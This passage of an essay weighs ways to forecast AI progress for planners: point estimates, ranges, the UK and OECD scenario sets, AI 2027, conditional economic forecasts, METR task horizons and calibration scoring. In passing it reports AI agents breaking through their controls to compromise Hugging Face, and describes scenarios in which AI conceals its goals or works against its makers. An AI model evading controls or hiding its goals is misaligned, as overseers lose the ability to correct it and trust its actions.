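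A period in this model is the time between forecast updates. If the department head reviews hiring once a year with fresh forecasts, the one-year figure probably matters more than the five-year one. The model treats conditions in different periods as independent, but AI progress in one period clearly depends on progress in earlier ones, so the model's exact results won't carry over. It also assumes the decision-maker can keep adjusting. The American Economic Association contrasts such planners with a farmer, who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't switch a couple of months later. The firm ordering a production line is committed in the same way as the farmer, while a department head who hires on one-year contracts can adjust each year.

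### Coordination

Moore's law is the best-known case of an industry organising itself around a forecast. A chip maker needs its suppliers' equipment to be ready at about the same time as its own next design, so the firms plan around a shared expectation of when the next generation is due. The research consortium SEMATECH developed the first roadmaps for the American semiconductor industry in 1987, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, a National Academies chapter. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law* (Schaller, 1996) notes that some people were already calling the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Gordon Moore came to a similar view, saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

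It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from people believing in it. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that hardly anyone had published research on what caused the pattern. Belief in Moore's law can't explain the whole trend, because Kurzweil's figures show computing speed per dollar growing exponentially before 1950, well before Moore made his prediction. A shared schedule also couldn't remove economic limits. HPCwire reported that the industry's final international roadmap, which covered the years to 2030, forecast that the traditional shrinking of transistors would become uneconomical in 2021.

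Chip makers could help their forecast come true by working to meet it. AI companies and their suppliers may be able to do the same, but a department head has no influence over when AI can do a three-day job.

A shared number can still be useful to people who can't affect the outcome. The Congressional Budget Office gives the US Congress one figure for each bill's effect on the federal deficit. In March 2017, for example, the Office and a congressional tax committee estimated that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The economist Charles Manski, who has long criticised this practice, examines the reasons for it in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018). A member of the Office's staff told him that federal accounts require a single figure. Manski also quotes another economist's view that people who estimate tax revenue could often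 honestly report twice or half the published number.

Manski accepts that some rules can't work without an agreed figure. The government allocates seats in the House of Representatives by state population, so it needs one number for each state even though every census contains errors. He would have the Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate and, if Congress must have one number, use a fixed convention to pick one between them. This would let Congress keep its accounts without treating the figure as certain. He also warns that a society that acts as if it already knows the answer has no reason to fund research into the question.

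### Accountability

Other people can check a forecast only if they know when it comes due. Ian Kelly, a fund manager at Schroders, thinks experts are bad at predicting anything, but he writes forecasts down whenever his team buys into a business. He explains in Trustnet's *Why market forecasts aren't completely useless* that forecasts "lay down a marker in time". Even an inaccurate forecast is useful in this way, because if the investment goes badly, the team can see which of its expectations was wrong.

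This use of forecasts seems to favour definite claims over probabilities. Kay points out in *Spotting a banking crisis is not like predicting the weather* that people want to know whether it will rain, and that a 10 per cent chance is consistent with both rain and dry weather. Arnold Kling makes the same objection at Econlib to a forecaster who gave a 50 per cent chance that Hurricane Sandy would flood part of the New York subway. Part of it did flood, but Kling thinks no outcome could have proved the forecaster wrong.

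Kay's complaint holds for a single forecast but not for a long record. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and forty of them happen, the forecasts were bad. But few people have made anything like a hundred comparable five-year forecasts of AI, so the complaint applies more strongly to them than to weather forecasts.

A forecast that gives a single value can still be hard to check. Schrittwieser's forecast of AI working a full eight-hour day had a date but no success rate, so people still disagree about whether he was right. A range with a date can be easier to check. Kelly mentions that the energy supplier Centrica predicts a high and a low figure for power prices two years ahead. For 2010 and 2012, he says, prices fell outside the range about a third of the time. Unless Centrica meant to miss that often, its ranges were too narrow.

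### Relief from uncertainty

A September 2026 column in The Irish Times asks, half in jest, why anyone should invest in a pension if, as a researcher at Anthropic forecasts, there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone by 2030. The forecast is little help to savers, because even someone who believes it has a nearly 90 per cent chance of living past 2030 and needing money. AI's effect on wages, prices and investment returns in those later years matters more to a pension, and a forecast of extinction doesn't cover it.

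Psychologists and economists disagree about how much people dislike uncertainty in general. In *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, Alquist assumes that people dislike it, at least when they have to make a choice. In *Is there any scientific evidence that humans don't like uncertainty?* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Josh Miller answers that it depends. He says people hate spoilers and seek out suspense, but he prefers to know the consequences when he is making a decision.

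Manski looked for evidence that the public can't cope with uncertainty and found little. Clinical psychologists study a severe intolerance of uncertainty, but they associate it with an anxiety disorder that affects at most about 7 per cent of people at some point in their lives. Manski concludes that the condition is too rare to justify false precision. A milder dislike of uncertainty could still be common and lead people to ask for a single number.

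### Does an audience need a single number?

Advisers often say that their clients won't accept anything but a single number. Manski repeats a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a likely range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." He also recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988 that a client needs a point estimate, not a bound.

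*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews studies in which people took confidence as a sign of knowledge and were more likely to choose advisers who gave precise estimates. People even preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right.

Gaertig and Simmons suspected that people dislike hesitant advisers more than they dislike uncertain advice, and tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that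 people didn't like it when a confident adviser added "probably".

The 2023 paper tests whether people follow such advice when money is at stake. In ten of its 12 studies, American sports fans predicted the scores or hits in upcoming games and then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human adviser. One group saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while the other also saw an interval, such as a 75 per cent chance of 30 to 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

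Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the advice. The effect was positive in nine of the ten sports studies and statistically significant in five. It is small, but it is the opposite of what you would expect from the Johnson story. It did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a forecaster with poor judgement could gain as much from adding an interval as one with good judgement.

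Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust directly in five experiments with 5,780 people. Their participants read short reports on such subjects as British unemployment. Some saw only the official figure of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence telling them that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments and expressed the changes in trust in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

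| Uncertainty given as | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians who produced it.

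In one of the online experiments, a range with a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but a range without one reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation. This is some evidence that readers want a single number, though they don't seem to mind seeing a range around it.

It is less clear whether this holds for five-year forecasts of AI. The sports results were due within days, and van der Bles and colleagues asked about present facts. Nobody can check the accuracy of a five-year forecast for years, and earlier studies found that people preferred overconfidence when they couldn't check an adviser's accuracy. The ranges would also be far wider. Van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of theirs without clearly reducing trust, but METR's different doubling times imply five-year task horizons that differ by a factor of about 3,300, and a client might reasonably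 find that range useless. Climate projections are a closer comparison. Gaertig and Simmons cite work in which people trusted scientists' projections of temperature and sea level more when they came with a 90 per cent interval.

### Forecasts as an exercise of power

Forecasts can also serve the people who issue them. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues that many predictions are "power plays in disguise". She gives the example of a technology executive who claims that his product will be the most important in history. He is selling it, and people who believe him and buy it help to make the claim true. She thinks that believing predictions uncritically "amounts to obeying in advance". She also objects to gloomy forecasts, because frightened people may hand more power to an executive who promises to control the danger he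 is creating.

Véliz also told The Irish Times that fear can paralyse people. She takes forecasters' wide disagreement as a sign that they are clueless. In one group, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. In another, 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The groups were forecasting different events over different periods, which explains some of the eighty-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

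Belief can do more to make some forecasts come true than others. It directly affects sales and investment, but it affects a model's score on a fixed test only through the money and effort that go into the model. Véliz herself says that predictions are self-fulfilling only if people act on them, and she notes that camera glasses have failed in the market before. The 2025 predictions by Musk, Altman and Amodei reached a huge audience and still hadn't come true by early 2026. Believing a warning can even keep it from coming true, if people act to prevent what it describes.

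Defenders of forecasting can reply that people who refuse to make forecasts still rely on them. Someone who pays into a pension for thirty years is assuming that financial markets will still function at the end. A department head who ignores AI and hires as usual has in effect forecast that nothing will change. Colleagues can challenge a written forecast, but they may not notice an unstated one. Véliz relies on forecasts too, because she wants people to build a better future by using causal relationships they partly understand, and that requires predicting the effects of their actions.

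This reply doesn't answer her complaint that technology companies choose the questions. A department head may have an excellent forecast of when AI will do month-long jobs and still never have asked which jobs people would rather keep.

### Deciding by a date without predicting a single value

A firm ordering a production line has to decide by the contract's signing deadline. It needs to know whether the line would pay for itself across the plausible range of sales, but it doesn't have to predict its exact sales in year three.

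Planning around one value saves effort, and Manski works out when it is safe. Suppose plans are scored from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. If the forecast is right, the best plan scores 0.8 and the next best 0.6. The planner knows nothing about how either would do if the forecast is wrong, so the worst case for choosing the first plan is that it scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the forecast has a probability p of being right, the first plan then has an expected score of 0.8p and the second 0.6p + (1 − p). The first is at least as good whenever p is above about 83 per cent, so a planner that confident can safely ignore every other outcome. At 30 per cent, ignoring them could lower the expected score by as much as 0.64. A department head might be 83 per cent sure of a rough figure for next year, but the record of AI forecasts doesn't justify that confidence about year five.

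Someone who plans around a single value also has no reason to spread risks. Manski gives the example of an investor choosing between stocks and bonds. An investor who acts as though one of them is certain to do better will put all their money into it.

Even when a plan must contain a single number, the best number may differ from the forecast. Suppose a department will need between 10 and 30 programmers in year three, depending on how fast AI improves, and every number in that range is equally likely. The middle forecast is 20. But if each missing programmer costs the department three times as much as each surplus one, it should keep hiring until the chance of needing one more falls to one in four, which happens at 25. The department head can't calculate that number from the middle forecast without knowing the range.

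## Scenario analysis as an alternative

Scenario analysis replaces a single forecast with a handful of different futures and asks how a plan would fare in each. It usually has six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the date it concerns.
2. List the uncertainties that could affect the decision.
3. Keep the few that matter most and are hardest to predict.
4. Combine their possible outcomes into a few distinct and coherent futures.
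5. Test the plan against each future.
6. Choose signs that would show which future is arriving.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies this method to AI. The Office fixed the date but left each department to supply its own decision, so that every department could use the scenarios.

The Office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, starting from five uncertainties. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team struck out those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the Office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, rewrote the evidence and added a more hopeful scenario called Augmented Growth. It scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

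| Scenario | Capability | Access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. A score of 1 means that by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, 3 means that it matches most people at most of them, and 5 means that it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

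The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios share the same trajectory of AI capability, but unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. So a minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 still wouldn't know which scenario to prepare for.

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios leave out nearly all of them. For example, they omit a future in which AI is highly capable but few organisations adopt it, though the Office itself considers this possible.

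The department head from the earlier examples could test a hiring plan this way. In the slow and middle scenarios, AI writes all or nearly all code by 2030, and in Take-Off it is far better than people at software engineering. A plan to hire people mainly to write code therefore fails in all five scenarios. The right number of staff is harder to determine. In Slow Burn, skilled people still do the open-ended work, so a hiring freeze would leave the department short. In Transformation Economy, AI carries out entire projects and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, though demand for experienced experts holds up. The department head could start hiring for judgement now and decide later how many people to employ in 2030.

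For the last step, the Office tells users to ask what they would need to measure, but it doesn't list signs to watch for. One sign for the department head might be AI that finishes month-long projects with only high-level direction, because this happens in the middle scenarios but not in the slow ones.

Signs of which scenario is unfolding can conflict. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders, opens with events from the previous six months that often pointed in very different directions. In one, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That fits both Open Frontier, where operators sometimes lose control of AI, and Take-Off, where AI conceals its goals. These two scenarios are at opposite ends of the capability scale, so the break-in is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

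A department can also weaken the test by choosing which scenarios to use. The Department of Health and Social Care used only the three faster ones, assumed advanced AI would be available, and asked how the health system should deploy it. Slow Burn, which it left out, includes a market correction in 2028 in which many start-ups collapse. A health service that relied on their products would need a plan for that.

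### The OECD's four paths

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, covers only AI capability. It describes each trajectory using the OECD's nine capability indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human ability. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

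Hobbs and colleagues also extended METR's task horizons at 50 per cent success to the middle of 2030:

| Progress | Indicator scores in 2030 | Assumption about task horizons | Software task horizon | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 2 to 3 | Level off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Slows | 2 to 4 | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
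| Continues | 3 to 4 | Keep doubling every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | 4 to 5 | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | DNA sequencing |

The days in this table are 24 hours long, so 24 days is 576 hours, or nearly three and a half working months by Kwa and colleagues' measure. A reader who assumes eight-hour working days will underestimate the task horizon by a factor of three.

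The indicators can show uneven progress, which a single task horizon can't. On the slowing path, AI gains a level in language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition but stays at level 2 in both physical skills. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants of each path, such as a "forgetful" AI that makes rapid progress in most respects but can't durably learn anything new after training. But whole-number scores hide smaller gains. Creativity also improves on the slowing path, but by less than a level, so its score doesn't change.

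These scenarios still depend on extrapolation. Someone has to choose the growth rates, although drawing four curves instead of one makes that choice visible. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10 per cent speed-up on the fastest path is fairly arbitrary. With a speed-up of 30 per cent, the same capabilities would arrive in 2027, and with 3 per cent they might arrive in 2034.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and conclude that the evidence can't rule any of them out. The experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to be on the slowing or continuing path, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

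### Have the slow scenarios already failed?

The OECD paper, published in February 2026, used evidence up to October 2025. Its scenario in which progress stalls has a software task horizon of four hours in 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 was released the same month as the paper, and METR estimated the model's horizon at just under 12 hours, or just over seven with the public tasks excluded.

Opus 4.6 was also ahead of the accelerating path. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes, METR's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025. Doubling every seven months brings that to about four hours by February 2026, and a 10 per cent speed-up adds only a few minutes this early. METR had changed its set of tasks since then, which may explain some of the gap.

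So software progress did not stall at the 2025 level, but it could still stall at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

AI may also pass the slowing path's figure for 2030 early. That figure amounts to 48 hours, three times the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so even at 207 days per doubling, the slowest of the METR rates used earlier, AI would pass 48 hours in spring 2027. But software task horizons have little bearing on robots or social skills, and the slowing path could still be right about those.

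Events in 2026 could not have ruled out the UK's two slow scenarios, because progress in both slows only after 2028. The Government Office for Science also knew about the 12-hour figure when it wrote them. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 as still limited at producing novel insights, and OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem casts some doubt on that. Even if the solution holds up, it may not contradict the scenarios, which already have AI beating experts in fields where answers are easy to check. Open-ended work, such as strategy and negotiation, would be a better test.

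The UK set has no scenario in which AI stops improving, since even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. A department that wants to test its plan against a complete halt would need to use the OECD's stalling scenario and raise that scenario's starting level.

### *AI 2027* and the trouble with detail

*AI 2027* tells a single dated story that splits into two endings. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that take over more and more of its research. China steals one of the models. Later, a leaked memo reveals evidence that a newer model is working against its makers, and an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending it does, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can control.

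The UK's Take-Off scenario has much the same elements, including automated AI research, concealed goals and a leaked memo. But it is one of five scenarios, and it describes the state of the world from 2029 onwards with little explanation of how each event leads to the next.

The detail in *AI 2027* is useful. The scenario specifies how much AI speeds up research, when a government notices and what it does, so a critic can attack a particular step, as titotal did with the growth curve. Because the steps have dates, its authors could also grade it against events.

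Each step added to a scenario makes the whole path less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With ten such steps, it is 11 per cent. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to bet against the scenario as a whole.

The same calculation applies to a detailed story in which AI disappoints, so it is not a reason to expect slow progress. It also doesn't make a story's outcome improbable, because other events may lead to the same outcome. For example, OpenBrain's research might become automated even if China failed to steal a model. Readers of *AI 2027* should therefore judge the chance of automated research separately from the chance of the plot.

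People tend to judge a scenario more likely when detail is added to it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations were. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

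### The case for scenarios

In 2014 Vipul Naik, who was researching forecasting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that scenarios suited AI better than quantitative forecasts, partly because uncertainty about AI was enormous. He quoted a colleague's view that nobody could reasonably be 70 per cent confident either that human-level AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. He also argued that a number does not make a forecast rigorous. Experts who answer a survey off the cuff may give precise figures with little thought, whereas writing a scenario forces them to work out how one development affects another. Finally, he pointed to climate, energy and land-use planning, where scenarios become more common as people look further ahead.

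The popularity of scenarios in other fields is weak evidence that they work. Naik conceded that some people may prefer them because they fear being proved wrong, which is close to the complaint that managers use scenarios to avoid decisions. He also thought numerical forecasts of the near future could be very valuable, particularly when forecasters record them and learn from their mistakes. His argument for scenarios is therefore stronger for looking several decades ahead than for looking one or even five years ahead.

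Scenarios are hard to prove wrong. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will include elements of each of its five scenarios, so almost any outcome would be consistent with the set. Naik addressed this by attaching signposts, observable events that would show whether the world was moving towards or away from each scenario, but the Office leaves its users to do this themselves.

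When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own. Someone who treats the five UK scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20 per cent chance, though the Office gave no such estimate. The Office says readers need to suspend some disbelief to get value from scenarios. Doing so helps people take an unwelcome future seriously, but it may also make them think that future is more likely.

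In experiments unrelated to AI, published in 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found that people who had worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but a wider range is better only if it contains the right answer more often.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. They raised their probabilities for so many of the outcomes that the total for mutually exclusive ones came to well over 100 per cent. Each future seemed more likely once they had imagined it in detail, but they didn't lower their probabilities for the others. Scenarios may therefore help people see that more than one thing could happen while making them worse at judging how likely each outcome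 is.

### Forecasts for each scenario

A forecaster can combine the two methods by giving each scenario a probability and then making a separate forecast for each. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Tetlock, did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They checked that each forecaster's scenario probabilities added up to 100 per cent.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 per cent completed the survey. They reweighted the economists by experience and region to make them more representative, but this can't correct for any difference in outlook between economists who will spend eight hours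 on such a survey and those who won't.

Participants first read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
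- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can cut years of research to months or even days.

An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a person could. On average, economists gave a 38.6 per cent chance to slow progress, 47.4 per cent to moderate progress and 14 per cent to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6 per cent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent.

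Participants then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, both overall and for each scenario. The median economist's overall forecast was 2.5 per cent growth a year in 2025–29 and again in 2045–49. If progress was rapid, the forecast for 2025–29 rose to 3.3 per cent. The groups differed more about the later period:

| Forecast of annual growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | Median | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
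|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |

Economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario, but they gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance, so it has little effect on their overall forecast of 2.5 per cent. If they expected growth of about 2.3 per cent otherwise, including the rapid scenario would raise the average only to about 2.5. (Karger and colleagues report medians, so this calculation is only approximate.) A finance ministry that saw only the overall figure would have no reason to prepare for a boom.

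The ministry would also miss a possible fall in employment. The share of adults in work or looking for it is now 62 per cent. In the rapid scenario, economists expected it to fall to 55 per cent by 2050, and experts attributed about half of the decline, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth.

Separate forecasts for each scenario help show why people disagree. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes remained even when the experts assumed the same level of progress. This is consistent with the two UK scenarios in which AI is equally capable but unemployment is very different.

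One reason for caution about this result is that the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists who accept the rapid scenario may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the study would count their disagreement as one about economics.

The slow scenario also covers too wide a range of outcomes. Someone who expects AI to stop improving in 2026 has to choose it, as does someone who expects all the progress it describes. The economists' 38.6 per cent therefore can't be divided between the OECD's stalling and slowing paths. "Slow" also means different things in different exercises. In the UK's slow scenarios, AI outperforms experts at software engineering and writes nearly all code, which is more than Karger and colleagues' slow scenario requires.

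The wording of a question can also change what the percentages mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had also been asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the wording caused a dispute in 2025. Panellists forecast what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario fitted best, and critics objected to reading their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Suppose every panellist is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which three-quarters of the panel will call moderate and one-quarter rapid. The average answer for rapid will be 25 per cent, although every panellist is sure that most of the panel will not choose it. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. This wording avoids the confusion but still relies on a panel's opinion in 2030.

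Forecasts for separate scenarios are also harder to score. If experts decide in 2030 that progress was moderate, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for slow or rapid progress. The most alarming forecasts are the least likely to be tested, because they are for the least likely scenario.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Such questions are closer to the choices governments face, but the answers are easy to misread. Forecasters might expect slower progress if the United States and China sign a treaty on AI, partly because a treaty is more likely when progress is already slow and neither side fears falling behind. A government that took the difference between the forecasts with and without a treaty as the treaty's effect would overestimate how much signing one would slow progress.

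## Ranges, probabilities and forecasts of when

A planner who prefers numbers to stories can ask the forecaster for a range for each date instead of a single value, or for the probability that AI will reach a milestone by each date.

### From an uncertain doubling time to a range

In this example the task horizon is again one hour, and a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that the doubling time will be between 89 and 207 days, the fastest and slowest of METR's rates, with a 10 per cent chance that it will be shorter and a 10 per cent chance that it will be longer. Because a shorter doubling time always gives a longer horizon, the forecaster can put 89 and 207 days into the growth formula to get an 80 per cent interval for the horizon at each date. A median needs one more assumption, which here is that the doubling time is equally likely to be above or below 136 days, the geometric mean of 89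 and 207.

| Years from now | Low end (207 days) | Median (136 days) | High end (89 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 3 | 39 hours | 270 hours | 5,050 hours |
| 5 | 450 hours | 11,000 hours | 1.5 million hours |

The one-year range runs from half a day to two days of work, and a department head can plan for both. The three-year range runs from one working week to two and a half years. The five-year range is far too wide for setting staff numbers. Averaging its two ends would make things worse, because the average is nearly 70 times the median.

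A forecaster can still answer a narrower question from a very wide range. Suppose the department head only wants to know whether AI will be able to do a job that takes a person a month, or 167 hours. To reach that level within one year, the doubling time must be at most 49 days. The limit is 148 days for three years and 247 days for five. If the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve that matches the 80 per cent interval, the chance is below 1 per cent for one year, 61 per cent for three years and 97 per cent for five. The five-year answer is nearly certain even though the five-year range is the widest, because almost all of that range lies above 167 hours.

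This method takes little more work than a point projection, but it fails if the interval for the doubling time is wrong. METR measured doubling times of 89 and 207 days in the past, and nobody has shown that future ones have an 80 per cent chance of falling between them. Even the current rate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall conclusion is that the speed-up is about twofold but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If task horizons had been doubling every 89 days and their growth then sped up by that much, they would double every 30 to 68 days, entirely outside the forecaster's interval.

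That calculation applies one company's results on easily checked tasks to the whole field. OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

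### Allowing for a break in the trend

All these figures assume that the doubling time, whatever it is, stays constant. A forecaster can drop that assumption by using a *mixture*, which gives each possibility a probability and its own forecast, then adds them together in proportion. Lindy's law, with the trend dated from 2019, gives a 30 per cent chance of a break within three years and 42 per cent within five. The effect depends on which way the trend breaks. In this table, a stall comes early enough to keep AI short of month-long jobs, and a jump takes it past them:

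| Chance that AI can do a month-long job | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend can't break | 61% | 97% |
| Every break is a stall | 42% | 56% |
| Every break is a jump | 72% | 98% |

If stalls are the only kind of break, an outcome that looked nearly certain for year five becomes only slightly more likely than not. The low end of the range also drops. Only 10 per cent of outcomes should fall below the low end of an 80 per cent interval, and the chance of a stall is 42 per cent, so the low end would depend on how early a stall could come. It might be a few hours instead of 450.

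Mixtures are easy to summarise badly. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of a textbook on AI safety, recommends them and gives an example in which one method puts three to four years between major breakthroughs and another puts one and a half to two. It suggests that the combined forecast might be two to three years with wider uncertainty. But neither method makes a gap of two to three years likely, so the mixture should have two peaks with a dip between them. Todd had the same problem when he chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster in this position should report both peaks.

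The mixture also needs a probability that the trend will break, and the probability from Lindy's law depends on the starting date the forecaster chooses for the trend.

### Are people's ranges wide enough?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that 90 per cent intervals contain the answer nine times out of ten. In November 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini posted about 30 forecasting questions on his website in *You should forecast the future of AI*. Readers were asked to give the probability of an event for half of the questions, and a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer for the other half. He promised to email participants a reminder of their forecasts every January until 2030.

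He found that people were overconfident before any of the answers were known. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0 to 100 per cent was certain to be right, but he reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that people gave ranges so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them. He found similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad.

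One question would not prove that people were badly calibrated, because calibration describes one person's answers to many questions, and careful forecasters who share the same information can all miss the same surprise. The pattern across all the questions is much stronger evidence. But the participants were volunteers with no stated reward for accuracy, and professional forecasters may do better.

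Asking several people helps to show how wide a range should be. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a mixture of all the experts' forecasts would be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own. Even an honest expert's range is therefore too narrow to represent the range of informed opinion.

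Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals. If those were 80 per cent intervals and the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Even with 50 unrelated questions, that forecaster's share of correct intervals would typically vary by about 6 percentage points by chance.

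### Scoring a range

Counting how many intervals contain the answer has a loophole. A forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges nine times out of ten and absurdly narrow ones the rest of the time, and appear perfectly calibrated. The *interval score* closes it by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

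Lower scores are better. For an 80 per cent interval, α is 0.2, so each point of a miss costs ten.

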